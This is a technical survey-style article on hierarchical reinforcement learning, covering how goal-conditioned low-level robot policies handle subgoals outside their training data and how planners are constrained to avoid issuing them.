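# Out-of-distribution subgoals given to goal-conditioned low-level policies

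## Goal-conditioned workers and the goals they were trained on

A goal-conditioned policy is a controller that takes the current state and a goal as inputs and outputs an action. In symbols, it is π(a | s, g), the probability of taking action a in state s given goal g. The same network can steer a robot to the kitchen or the hall, depending on the goal it receives. Designers often use such a policy as the lower level of a two-level system. The upper level is a planner, which divides a long task into intermediate targets called subgoals and passes them down one at a time. The lower-level policy, called the worker, chooses actions to reach each subgoal.

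A worker learns from a limited set of situations and goals, and a planner can command goals outside that set. Some of these goals are achievable but new to the worker, and others are impossible for any controller to reach. The robot's behaviour then depends on how the worker's network generalises, so it helps to know which goals the worker was trained on and from which situations.

### The two levels

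The arrangement goes back at least to 1992, when Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* described a chain of managers in which each one sets tasks for the one below and rewards it for obeying, even if the task was a mistake. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and numerical reward.) Their maze-solving program was slower at first than an ordinary learner, partly because it had to learn not to attempt impossible actions. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul et al., 2015) presented a single learned function, V(s, g), that estimates future reward from any state under any goal and generalises across both.

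*Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2020) describes the usual formal setup. The planner issues a subgoal g every k steps, where k is fixed in advance. For those k steps, the worker draws its actions from π(a | s, g). Its reward at each step is the negative distance between the subgoal and the state it has just reached. Only the planner receives the task reward. Even a perfect worker can reach only some states within k steps.

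A subgoal can be a full state, a position, a picture of the desired scene, a vector of numbers that only the two networks can interpret, or a sentence. Sentences have become common in robotics because of vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map camera images and an instruction in words to robot actions. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Most VLA policies start as vision-language models trained on images and text from the web, and are then trained on robot recordings to produce movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a hierarchical version in which one model turns the user's request into an intermediate target, and a separately trained model turns that target into a short sequence of actions called a chunk. The target may be a subtask in words, a two-dimensional path, a goal image or a motion command.

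*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) treats a language instruction as an implicit goal state, so the task is complete when the world matches what the sentence means. On that reading, a VLA policy is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal g is text, though text specifies less precisely than a coordinate when the goal has been reached.

### How workers learn, and from which pairs

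A worker that practises on randomly chosen goals misses nearly all of them at first, and a simple hit-or-miss reward gives every miss the same score. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn from these misses. For example, a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net would have scored if the net had been further right. The algorithm therefore stores the trajectory a second time, relabelled as if the goal had been a state the worker reached, which in the simplest version is the last one. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the worker picks but not what those actions do to the world. On a toy problem of flipping bits one at a time to match a target string, a standard learner handled up to 13 bits, while the same learner with hindsight relabelling handled 50. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at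 Once* (2026) still lists hindsight relabelling as the most common form of goal relabelling.

Imitation produces similar data more directly. In goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, the training program picks a state and action from a recorded trajectory and a later state from the same trajectory as the goal, then adjusts the network to make the recorded action more probable given that state and goal. VLA policies learn from demonstrations paired with a sentence naming the task. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed it. This training may not include the planner's own wording. For example, *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) trains its worker on the subtask instructions supplied with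 a dataset and uses a planner's generated sentences only at run time.

For example, suppose a maze has a corridor that runs from cell A through B to C. At C, the worker can turn into a side room, F, or step off a ledge into D, a pit with no way back up. Another cell, E, also opens onto C. If the first recorded walk is A, B, C, D, pairing each state with every later state as a goal gives six (state, goal) pairs: (A, B), (A, C), (A, D), (B, C), (B, D) and (C, D).

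Four cells make twelve ordered pairs, and the recording used to train the worker lacks the six that run backwards. Going from B to A, C to A or C to B is easy, since it only requires walking back along the corridor. Going from D to A, B or C is impossible because of the ledge. Since all six pairs are missing, the recording doesn't show which of them are possible.

A second recording, E, C, F, adds the pairs (E, C), (E, F) and (C, F). The worker has now trained with A as a start and with F as a goal, but never with both together. The recordings do contain the route A, B, C, F, but in two pieces from different walks.

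For this reason, a worker's training distribution is over state-goal pairs (s, g), not over goals alone. Sampling from it means choosing a trajectory, then a state on it, then a goal from the states that follow. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a five-state example in which two different controllers collect the data. Neither controller ever travels from state 2 to state 4, so the pair (2, 4) never appears in the data, although both states do and a path through state 3 connects them. Even an infinite amount of data from these controllers would not include that pair. In the paper's experiments, workers trained purely by imitating recorded actions failed on such pairs despite abundant data.

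Reinforcement learning methods that pass value estimates backwards from one state to the one before it can in principle join the pieces, which researchers call stitching. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for goal-reaching from fixed recordings, includes maze datasets whose trajectories span at most four cells, while the test goals require joining up to eight of them. In the largest maze, the goal can lie 30 cells from the start, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025). A simulated four-legged robot using the best of the six methods compared in *OGBench* reached 65% of its goals in that maze after training on long trajectories, and 2% after training on short ones. That method has its own planner, so the drop can't be attributed to the worker alone. Still, the goals were achievable in both cases, and the main difference was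 which pairs the recordings covered.

Some workers also train on goals that were not reached. Andrychowicz and colleagues keep the original, missed goal in memory alongside the relabelled copy, with a reward of −1 at every step. Those entries lower the estimated value of the actions that missed, but they don't show which action would have worked, or whether any would have.

Other methods pair states with goals drawn at random from the whole dataset. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such goals in the mixture for both its value estimates and its policies. This covers more state-goal pairs, but *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) explains that the policy then learns to copy an action recorded on the way to one place when told to go somewhere else. Perhaps for that reason, *Chain-of-Goals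 Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) draws 30% of the goals for its value function at random but takes the goals for its policy only from the same trajectory. Some recent VLA policies also learn from failed episodes, which, Kadam and Parsa note, carry labels for how good the episode or action was, but labeled failures at possible tasks are not examples of impossible tasks.

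### Unfamiliar, infeasible, or out of time

An out-of-distribution goal may still be reachable, though people often use the term as if it meant "impossible". A state-goal pair is unfamiliar if it is rare or absent in the training data. A goal is infeasible if the environment prevents any policy from reaching it from the current state. A feasible goal can still be too far away to reach in the k steps the planner allows.

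Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, give a definition that handles the time limit and the worker's skill together. Let D_π(s, g) be the number of steps that policy π takes to reach g for the first time, starting from s. If it never arrives, the number is infinite. The τ-feasibility of the goal is then

p(D_π(s, g) ≤ τ),

the probability that this policy gets there within τ steps. It is the sum of the probabilities of first arriving at step 1, at step 2, and so on up to step τ.

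Suppose the worker in the maze is at A and is told to reach F. It always walks to C. From there, it turns into F half the time and steps off the ledge the other half, as it did in the recording that began at A. The route takes three steps, so the feasibility is 0 with τ = 2 and 0.5 with τ = 3. It stays at 0.5 for every longer limit because the pit has no exit. A better policy would have a feasibility of 1 with τ = 3, so the shortfall is due to the worker's policy rather than the maze.

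Zhao and colleagues call a target τ-feasible if this probability is above zero, so even a subgoal that the worker reaches once in a thousand attempts qualifies. The probability itself is more useful than the label for deciding whether to issue a command.

Familiarity and feasibility vary independently, and the same maze supplies a case for each combination.

| | Feasible from here | Infeasible from here |
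|---|---|---|
| **Familiar pair** | From A to D, along the recorded walk | From A to D, after someone has blocked the corridor with a glass pane that the worker's sensors miss |
| **Unfamiliar pair** | From A to F, whose two halves lie in separate recordings | From D to A, back up the ledge |

The glass pane illustrates the upper right cell, where a well-practised command is impossible. As long as the maze stays the same and the worker observes everything relevant, a pair relabelled with a later state is feasible, because the worker was recorded making that journey. A well-practised command can be impossible only if the world has changed in a way the worker can't observe, or if the training method also stores goals the worker missed or had already left behind. A test that treats unfamiliar commands as infeasible will therefore wrongly reject the walk from A to F and wrongly approve the one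 into the glass.

Infeasible goals also differ among themselves. Zhao and colleagues study planners that generate their own targets, and they sort single-state targets into three kinds:

- **Reachable states**, which some policy can reach from the current state given unlimited time. F from A is one, even when k is 2 and the deadline rules it out.
- **"States" that cannot exist** anywhere in the environment, such as a position inside a wall.
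- **Real states closed off from here**, such as A once the worker has dropped into D.

In the test game, an agent on a grid with lava must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. The agent cannot put either item down, so after it picks up the sword, it can no longer reach any state in which it is empty-handed. Those states are still possible in the game, and some were reachable a moment earlier. A generated image of the grid with no agent, however, shows a state that can never exist.

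The two kinds of infeasible target require different checks. A close enough inspection of the target alone could reveal that a picture has no agent in it, but detecting that cell A is out of reach requires knowing that the worker is in D. Relabelling with later states from the same trajectory gives the learner no examples of either kind, because a recorded trajectory cannot end in a state that does not exist or one that was unreachable from its start. Taking goals from earlier in the trajectory as well adds some unreachable states, such as A for a worker already in D, but never a state that cannot exist. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a separate feasibility evaluator on a mixture of states from the same episode, states from other episodes and generated targets.

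### No output for "I cannot do this"

An ordinary policy has no mechanism for rejecting a goal. For each pair (s, g), π(a | s, g) assigns the available actions probabilities that sum to one, so the policy always outputs an action. The network accepts any g in the right format, including the coordinates of a point inside a wall or an instruction to fetch an object that is not in the room.

RT-2's underlying model can write ordinary text, but when it receives a robot task, Brohan and colleagues restrict its output to valid action tokens. These encode eight integers: three for change of position, three for rotation, one for the gripper, and one that ends the episode. Only the last does not command movement, and it is meant to signal successful completion. A worker could output zero movement, but a planner could not tell that from a pause.

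Jang and colleagues observe that labelled demonstrations contain no examples in which the robot should hold still, and that some data pipelines also delete the moments when the robot was stationary. A policy trained this way outputs a chunk of actions for every input, even when the instruction names nothing the robot can do.

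## Why planners issue goals outside the worker's training, and how to constrain them

A worker outputs actions for any goal in the right format, so the planner has to avoid goals the worker can't handle. Planners fail at this for several reasons. A planner that searches for the subgoal with the best predicted result tends to choose subgoals for which the prediction is wrong. A planner trained alongside its worker relies on data from earlier versions of that worker, and one trained separately has no data from the worker at all. Each problem has its own remedies, but most of them keep the planner close to past data, which also excludes new goals that would have worked.

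### Searches that find prediction errors

Many planners use a world model, a network that predicts which state will follow from a sequence of actions. They look for the sequence whose predicted state is closest to the goal. A common search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples a few hundred sequences, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal, samples the next batch around them, and repeats.

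Some candidates score well because they would work and others only because the model is wrong about them, and the search keeps both kinds. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the predicted cost of a candidate a as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a),

where c_real is the cost of the outcome that would really occur and ε is the model's error. Suppose that N candidates are equally good in reality and that their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost then looks better than it is by up to about σ√(2 ln N). That is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000, so the bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and in direct proportion to the size of the errors.

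CEM also samples each new batch mostly near the earlier candidates that scored well. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the search therefore keeps returning to sequences where the model's error improves the score, even if such errors are rare in the training data.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect by executing a planner's current plan after every round of CEM. In one task, the planner used a published world model, DINO-WM, to steer through a door between two rooms. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

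These planners choose actions without subgoals, but a search over subgoals has the same weakness. Simple filters were of limited use. When Tian and colleagues restricted every action to the range found in the training data, success on the door task rose from 39% to 52%. On another two-room task, success fell from 77% to 70% even though the planner now almost never lost a solution it had found, which suggests that the restriction also excluded useful actions. A standard novelty score, the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, separated failing plans from working ones no better than chance, because the model predicted realistic final states even for plans that failed.

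A consistency check worked better. A small network estimates which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't match those estimates. On the door task, this raised success from 39% to 76%.

### Hi-LeWM, a planner on top of a frozen worker

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) studied the same weakness in a planner that issues subgoals. It started with LeWorldModel (LeWM), a flat planner, meaning one that uses no subgoals. LeWM encodes each camera image as a vector and uses CEM to find actions whose predicted final vector is close to the goal's. The paper's extension, Hi-LeWM, keeps LeWM unchanged as the worker and adds a planner above it. The worker is therefore a search procedure rather than a policy network, but it still takes a subgoal and outputs actions.

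The planner uses macro-actions, vectors of 32 numbers that each summarise a short run of ordinary actions. One new network encodes recorded runs of actions as macro-actions, and another predicts the state vector that follows each macro-action. CEM then tries sequences of macro-actions and picks the one whose last predicted state is nearest the goal. The worker receives the first predicted state as its subgoal.

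This design can go wrong in two ways. The prediction network is trained only on macro-actions from real movements, while CEM can try any 32 numbers. The search also scores only the last predicted state, although the worker has to act on the first.

The main test was PushT, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to match a goal image. The goal is a state recorded 25, 50 or 75 steps after the start in a demonstration. Each number below is the average for one setting over three runs of 50 episodes. The flat and replanning rows give the best of several settings at each distance.

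| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LeWM | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hi-LeWM, free search, regular replanning | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hi-LeWM, free search, one plan at the start | 90.7% | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Hi-LeWM, search near recorded macro-actions, regular replanning | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Hi-LeWM, search near recorded macro-actions, one plan at the start | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

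With free search, adding a planner made the results worse at every distance. To find out which level was failing, Caselli and colleagues replaced the planner's output with oracle subgoals, which were known-good intermediate states recorded later in the same demonstration. At 50 steps, success rose to 73.3%, compared with 52.7% for the flat planner, so the same worker could do much better with good subgoals. When the researchers decoded the planner's own subgoals into images, they were blurred and the objects had no clear position.

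The table gives the mean squared error between the planner's predictions and the states in the demonstration at each of two successive subgoals.

| Source of the macro-actions | First subgoal | Second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstration | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| CEM | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With macro-actions from the demonstration, small mistakes accumulate and the error grows from one subgoal to the next. With CEM's macro-actions, the final prediction is almost perfect because the search selected for that, but the first prediction is more than four times as far off as with the demonstration's macro-actions. The first-subgoal error alone doesn't prove that the subgoal is bad, since a different but workable route would also depart from the recording. However, the blurred images and the success of the oracle subgoals make such a route unlikely.

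The remedy is to search near macro-actions that came from real behaviour. Caselli and colleagues encode many recorded action sequences and store them in a bank. Each candidate is then

ξ = ξ_bank + λε,

where ξ_bank is a randomly chosen sequence from the bank, ε is a random change, and λ sets how large the change can be. CEM adjusts only the distribution of the changes. With regular replanning, success rose from 38.7% to 48.7% at 50 steps, still below the flat planner, and from 15.3% to 32.7% at 75.

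In staged execution, the planner chooses all its subgoals once at the start and the worker pursues each for a fixed time. Combined with the restricted search, this reached 64.0% at 50 steps but only 22.0% at 75. A fixed plan avoids disruption from replanning, but the planner can't correct a wrong forecast.

The restriction lowers performance at 25 steps. With staged execution, free search reached 90.7% and restricted search 70.7%. The restriction can also be too tight. In a related experiment, Caselli and colleagues trained versions in which the planner had to choose from a fixed vocabulary of macro-actions. At 75 steps, a vocabulary of 128 gave 34% success, compared with 20% for the unrestricted version in the same comparison. A vocabulary of 16 also gave 20%, and at 50 steps it did worse than the unrestricted version, with 38% against 46%.

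### Penalties that keep subgoals realistic

Earlier planners addressed the problem by adding a penalty to the search. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) introduced LEAP, which plans a chain of subgoal images for a worker. LEAP scores the chain with a value function V(s, g, t), which predicts how close the worker will be to goal g after t steps from state s. A value of zero means the worker reaches g, and more negative values mean it ends up farther away. The planner tries to bring the value of every link close to zero.

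Most possible arrays of pixels aren't pictures of anything, however, and V is reliable only for images like those in its training data. LEAP therefore searches over short vectors z that a second network decodes into images. That network, a variational autoencoder, learned from images of the environment, so typical vectors decode into realistic pictures. The planner minimises

‖V⃗‖ − λ Σ_k log p(z_k),

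where V⃗ lists the predicted misses along the chain, p(z_k) is the probability of the k-th vector under the autoencoder's prior, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The prior is a standard normal distribution, so the penalty grows with a vector's squared distance from the centre of the space.

When Nasiriany and colleagues searched directly over pixels instead, the planner found images that had high values under V but did not correspond to any state of the environment, and it performed much worse on the navigation task.

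Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, express a similar idea as a limit on the planner's probability distribution. Their planner, π^H, proposes a subgoal s_g about halfway between the current state s and the final goal g. A value function estimates the number of steps on each side, and the cost of a subgoal is the larger of the two estimates. Minimising this cost alone can produce impossible robot poses or other states that look close to both ends but that the worker can't reach. The planner therefore solves

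maximise E[A(s_g | s, g)] subject to D_KL(π^H(· | s, g) ‖ p_s) ≤ ε.

Here A is the advantage of a subgoal, meaning how much lower its cost is than the average for the planner's current proposals. The distribution p_s covers valid states, and in practice the program samples it from states the agent has visited. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the planner's proposals depart from p_s, and ε is the permitted amount. The solution has a simple form:

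π*(s_g | s, g) ∝ p_s(s_g) exp(A(s_g | s, g) / λ),

where a larger λ keeps the planner closer to the data.

For example, suppose state X makes up 1% of the data and has an advantage of 2, while state Y makes up 10% and has an advantage of 0. With λ = 1, their weights are about 0.07 and 0.10, so the planner proposes Y more often. With λ = 0.5, the weight of X rises to about 0.55, and the planner proposes X far more often. A state that never occurs in the data has a weight of zero, however high its advantage.

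In this method, the planner only guides the worker's training, and the worker runs alone afterwards. Even so, without the penalty, the proposed subgoals in a U-shaped maze drifted far from the middle of the route, and a simulated four-legged robot failed to learn the hardest journeys.

Both penalties depend on how typical a state is in general, not on whether the worker can reach it from its current position. In the maze of the previous section, cell A is a typical state, so both penalties would be low for it even when the worker is stuck in the pit at D. Only a low estimate from the value function could rule A out, and errors in the value function were the original problem. Adjacency constraints address this more directly by penalising subgoals that are too many steps away.

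### Planners and workers that learn together

When both levels learn at the same time, each trains against an outdated version of the other. In the same maze, suppose an inexperienced worker at A receives the subgoal C but only reaches B. The planner's memory then records that the command "C" leads to B, which becomes misleading once the worker learns to reach C reliably. The planner changes too, and may start to issue subgoals that the worker has not practised.

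Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, correct the planner's memory in a method called HIRO. Before reusing an old entry, the program replaces the original subgoal with one that would make the current worker behave as the old worker did. It looks for the subgoal g̃ that maximises

−½ Σ_i ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²,

where a_i is the action the old worker took in state s_i, and μ(s_i, g̃_i) is the action the current worker would take there under the new subgoal. HIRO expresses subgoals as changes in position, so g̃_i is the part of the change still remaining at step i. Since the program can't test every possible subgoal, it compares ten: the original one, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. In the maze example, the entry would probably become "command B, arrive at B".

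Without the correction, HIRO still learned fairly well on easier tasks but did significantly worse on harder ones, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to push a block out of its way or into a gap to make a bridge. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker first, on random goals, and then freezing it. This improved performance on a simple task of gathering apples but reduced it on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to keep learning as the robot reached new parts of the environment.

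HIRO's relabelling makes old replay entries consistent with the current worker, but it does not penalise unreachable subgoals. The planner receives only the task reward, so if an unreachable subgoal sends the worker in a useful direction, the planner can learn to keep issuing it.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) describes Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which includes a penalty but first applies a simpler correction. If the planner commands C and the worker reaches B, the program records the command as B. The planner thus learns as if the worker always reached its subgoal. However, the recorded commands include only places that the worker reached within its time limit of H steps, so the planner has no data on more distant subgoals and can greatly overestimate their value.

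To correct them, the program tests some of the planner's subgoals, 30% of the time in the experiments. During a test, the worker acts without its usual random exploration. If it misses the subgoal within H steps, the program records the original subgoal with a reward of −H and ignores what happens afterwards. With H = 5, for example, a missed test scores −5, while an ordinary subgoal that doesn't complete the task scores −1. The program also limits all value estimates to between −H and 0, so the planner learns to give a subgoal that fails its test the lowest possible value.

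The effect depends on why the worker missed. If even a perfect worker would need more than H steps, the planner receives only penalties for that subgoal and learns to avoid it. If the current worker fails but a better one would succeed, the entries conflict, because some record the place as a successful destination and others penalise it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018), which describes the same algorithm, notes this conflict but says it should fade as the worker improves.

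Levy and colleagues tested both extremes. Without subgoal tests, the planner always learned to set subgoals that were too far away, and its value estimates for them were high. Penalising every miss, including those during the worker's exploration, also made performance significantly worse. The planner probably chose subgoals that were too close because random variation was less likely to make the worker miss them. It then needed longer sequences of subgoals, which took longer to learn.

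Comparisons of the two methods have produced conflicting results. Hierarchical Actor-Critic significantly outperformed HIRO on all three of Levy and colleagues' simulated robot tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two styles of relabelling in a U-shaped maze and found HIRO's better, though both led to faster learning than no relabelling.

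### Planners and workers trained apart

In robotics, designers often train the two levels separately on the same human demonstrations. The planner then learns to propose subgoals in the style of a human operator, some of which the worker can't reach. The worker, for its part, has never practised on the planner's subgoals. Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, try to close this gap with a method called ORCHID. The planner generates a series of subgoal images from a camera view and an instruction. The worker turns the current image and the next subgoal image into a chunk of actions. Training then goes through a loop:

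1. Train the planner and the worker separately on the available demonstrations.
2. Run them together several times from each starting situation, and keep the first attempt that completes the task.
3. Add these successful attempts to the demonstrations and train both levels again.

The planner now learns from images of states this worker passed through, and the worker learns from actions that completed the task while it followed this planner.

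Grislain and colleagues tested ORCHID on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm tries to complete up to five tasks in a row. After three rounds, the average number of tasks completed rose from 2.69 to 4.28, and the share of runs that completed all five rose from 29.2% to 71.3%. A fourth, longer round raised these to 4.52 and 77.7%. FLOWER, a VLA policy with 950 million parameters and far more pre-training data, averaged 4.35. On a simpler set of block-moving tasks, one round raised success from 70% to over 94%.

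ORCHID also adds training data at each round, and the extra data alone might explain the gains, even if the levels are no better matched. To separate the two effects, Grislain and colleagues trained each level on either a set of successful runs or an equally large set of human demonstrations. The last column gives the pixel distance between the final subgoal image and the robot's camera image when the worker tried to reach that subgoal.

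| Planner learned from | Worker learned from | Tasks in a row | Miss at last subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | 2.69 | 16.73 |
| Successful runs | Demonstrations | 2.45 | 14.58 |
| Demonstrations | Successful runs | 2.86 | 15.60 |
| Successful runs | Successful runs | 2.89 | 12.80 |

Retraining only the planner brought its subgoals closer to what the worker could reach, but the robot completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues suggest that this is because an image leaves out important details, such as the gripper's approach angle. The worker can match the image and still be badly placed for the next step. Retraining only the worker gave most of the improvement, and retraining both gave slightly more.

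One round of mutual adaptation with equal amounts of data added 0.20 tasks, while three rounds with a growing dataset added 1.59. The experiment supports the claim that matching the two levels helps, but matching alone accounted for only a small part of the full gain.

The method also narrows what each level can do. A task adds nothing to the new data if every attempt at it fails, so training stalls when the initial success rate is close to zero. The worker also becomes specialised to its planner and may do worse with another. Given correct subgoals from human demonstrations, the worker trained on successful runs completed 87.6% of individual tasks, compared with 90.0% for the original worker.

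### Finding the level at fault

When a two-level system fails, its success rate doesn't show whether the planner chose a bad subgoal or the worker failed to reach a good one. Substituting oracle subgoals, as in the Hi-LeWM experiment, helps to separate the two. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to HIQL, the method that dropped from 65% to 2% in OGBench's largest maze. The experiment kept HIQL's worker but replaced its planner with a program that always sets the subgoal to the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest route. The original system succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of the eight difficult maze tasks tested, while the version with oracle subgoals succeeded about 90% of the time.

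The planner was therefore the main problem, although it wasn't producing impossible states. HIQL trains its planner to imitate states that occurred k steps later in the recordings, with more weight on those that seem to bring the agent closer to the goal. Keeping a planner close to the data can't help if it chooses the wrong states from that data.

Ahn and colleagues trace the bad choices to the value function, which discounts distant rewards. For example, with a discount of 0.99 per step and a reward of −1 for each step, moving from 50 steps away from the goal to 25 improves the ideal value by about 17, while moving from 1,000 to 975 improves it by only about 0.001. At long range, a small error in the estimate can therefore make a move toward the goal look like a move away from it, and the planner then learns to imitate the wrong movements.

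They solve this by training the planner's value function on jumps of several steps at a time, which shortens the effective distance. In the largest maze, with the short recordings that had reduced HIQL's success rate to 2%, the rate rose to 37%. For a simulated humanoid in a maze of the same size, it rose from 28% to 79%.

A high score with oracle subgoals is good evidence that the worker can follow them. However, the oracle in the HIQL experiment supplied subgoals that were both correct and close, so the experiment didn't show how well the worker would handle correct subgoals that were further away. A low score may only mean that the worker has adapted to a different kind of subgoal. After three rounds of ORCHID, the worker completed 91.2% of individual tasks with subgoals from human demonstrations and 92.1% with its own planner's subgoals.

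If the planner is at fault, a second test can show whether its search or its scoring has failed. Jia and colleagues take a known working solution and score it with the planner's own model. If it scores better than every candidate the planner tried, the search missed a solution the planner would have chosen, so a better search could help. Otherwise, the model ranks a failing candidate at least as highly as the working solution, and more search is likely to exploit that error further.

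Whether the search or the scoring causes a failure varies by task. On short PushT problems with DINO-WM, the search had missed the known solution in 29 of 34 failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the scoring caused every failure. Doubling the distance to the goal also turned half of DINO-WM's PushT failures into scoring failures. The Hi-LeWM forecasts at 50 steps fit that pattern. The final predicted error was 0.216 for the demonstrated macro-actions and 0.011 for CEM's choices, so the planner's model gave the worse plan a better score.

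## What workers do with unfamiliar positions and states

Even a careful planner sends the worker some out-of-distribution subgoals. Training adjusts the worker's actions only for the state-goal pairs in its data, and many functions that match on those pairs differ elsewhere. Which of them the worker learns depends on its architecture, inputs and training method. Its behavior on an unfamiliar pair may therefore have little to do with the planner's subgoal.

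### One command, three workers

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor at up to 0.5 m per step. Every training recording starts at 0 m and runs straight to a goal at most 2 m away. The planner now commands a goal at 6 m, beyond a wall at 4 m, so the command is unfamiliar and infeasible. Consider three workers that perform perfectly on the trained goals.

The first has learned a linear rule with clipped speed:

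a = clip(g − s, −0.5, 0.5),

where s is the robot's position, g is the goal and a is the next move. At the start, g − s is 6, so the robot moves forward at full speed. After eight steps it hits the wall. The difference is now 2, the output is still 0.5, and the robot keeps pushing. This is confident failure. The remaining distance of 2 m is also within the trained range, so a check that measured only the distance to the goal would now accept the command.

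The second worker stores the recorded pairs of position and goal, and copies the action from the nearest one. At 0 m, the nearest pair to (0, 6) is (0, 2), so the robot moves forward. At 2 m, the nearest pair to (2, 6) is (2, 2), where the recorded robot had reached its goal and stopped, so the worker stops too. This is silent substitution, because the worker acts just as it would have if the planner had commanded 2 m.

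The third worker estimates how much distance would remain after each possible move and picks the move with the lowest estimate. From the start, a step forward really leaves 5.5 m and a step back leaves 6.5 m. The estimates are accurate for trained goals, but no training example constrains them for a goal 6 m away. If the estimates are 5.8 m for the step forward and 5.2 m for the step back, the robot backs away from the goal. At the next position the errors may favour the other direction, which would make the robot move erratically.

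Removing the wall makes the 6 m goal achievable without making it any more familiar.

| Worker | Wall at 4 m | No wall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | Pushes against the wall | Reaches 6 m |
| Nearest recording | Stops at 2 m | Stops at 2 m |
| Badly extrapolated value | Could go anywhere | Could go anywhere |

### The same failures in trained networks

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, ran an experiment similar to the corridor example. A point moves around a plane, and the best policy is the same clipped rule in two dimensions. The training goals lay mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals lay all around circles of radius 10 and 20.

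Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of supervised goal-reaching, generalised well when trained on clean expert recordings, as the linear worker did with no wall. When trained on noisy recordings, it fitted the noise and failed. DDPG+HER, a value-based method, overestimated the value of unfamiliar actions and produced odd trajectories. CQL+HER, another value-based method, lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. When trained on clean expert recordings, it stayed in the upper half of the plane, closer to the behaviour of the nearest-recording worker. The type of method is therefore only a rough guide to how a worker will fail.

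Retrieval-like behaviour also appears in large robot policies. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that the VLA policy π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of 381 runs on altered tasks. The paper uses "retrieval-like" to describe the motion and makes no claim about the mechanism.

*Topological Necessities* (Shi and Li, 2026) provides a real counterpart to the wall. Shi and Li added a physical wall to a simulated humanoid's maze while the planner kept using its old routes. The worker went into the blocked corridor, and 93% of episodes ran out of time. Only 7.3% succeeded, compared with 92.0% when the planner rebuilt its routes from the recordings that did not cross the wall. The program that chose between routes also contributed to the failures, because it would not switch to the other route while the robot was stuck so far from it. The blocked targets were familiar,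 like the command into the glass pane in the earlier maze.

A worker can move erratically even without a value function. *Hyper-GoalNet* (2025) describes a worker in which one network takes the goal as input and generates the weights of the policy network. An unfamiliar goal can therefore change the whole policy, and the paper lists erratic policies as a key failure mode.

Some workers stall instead. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) tested robot-arm policies on tasks such as putting a mug on a plate, with the plate outside the area used in training. One baseline, BT, adds corrections to a reference that advances with time. Once the robot fell behind the reference, it could not catch up and froze. Another baseline, FLOW, often failed to grasp the mug, even though the mug was where it had been in training. The network takes the whole scene as input, so an unfamiliar goal can disrupt a part of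 the task that has not changed.

### Distant landmarks as subgoals

Shi and Li provide the most detailed recent evidence on subgoals that are too far away. Their planner uses recorded successes to find landmarks, narrow places that every successful trip along a route must cross. The worker trains on targets a short way ahead in the same trajectory, 5 to 50 steps in one version, so a distant landmark falls outside its training distribution. The planner normally sends the worker a nearby waypoint and updates it at every step.

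To test landmarks as direct commands, Shi and Li left the worker unchanged and sent it the next landmark instead of the nearby waypoint. The worker had not trained on these targets, but the simulated four-legged robot still completed most episodes. Its success rate fell from 96.7% to 84.0% on one maze task and from 97.3% to 94.0% on another.

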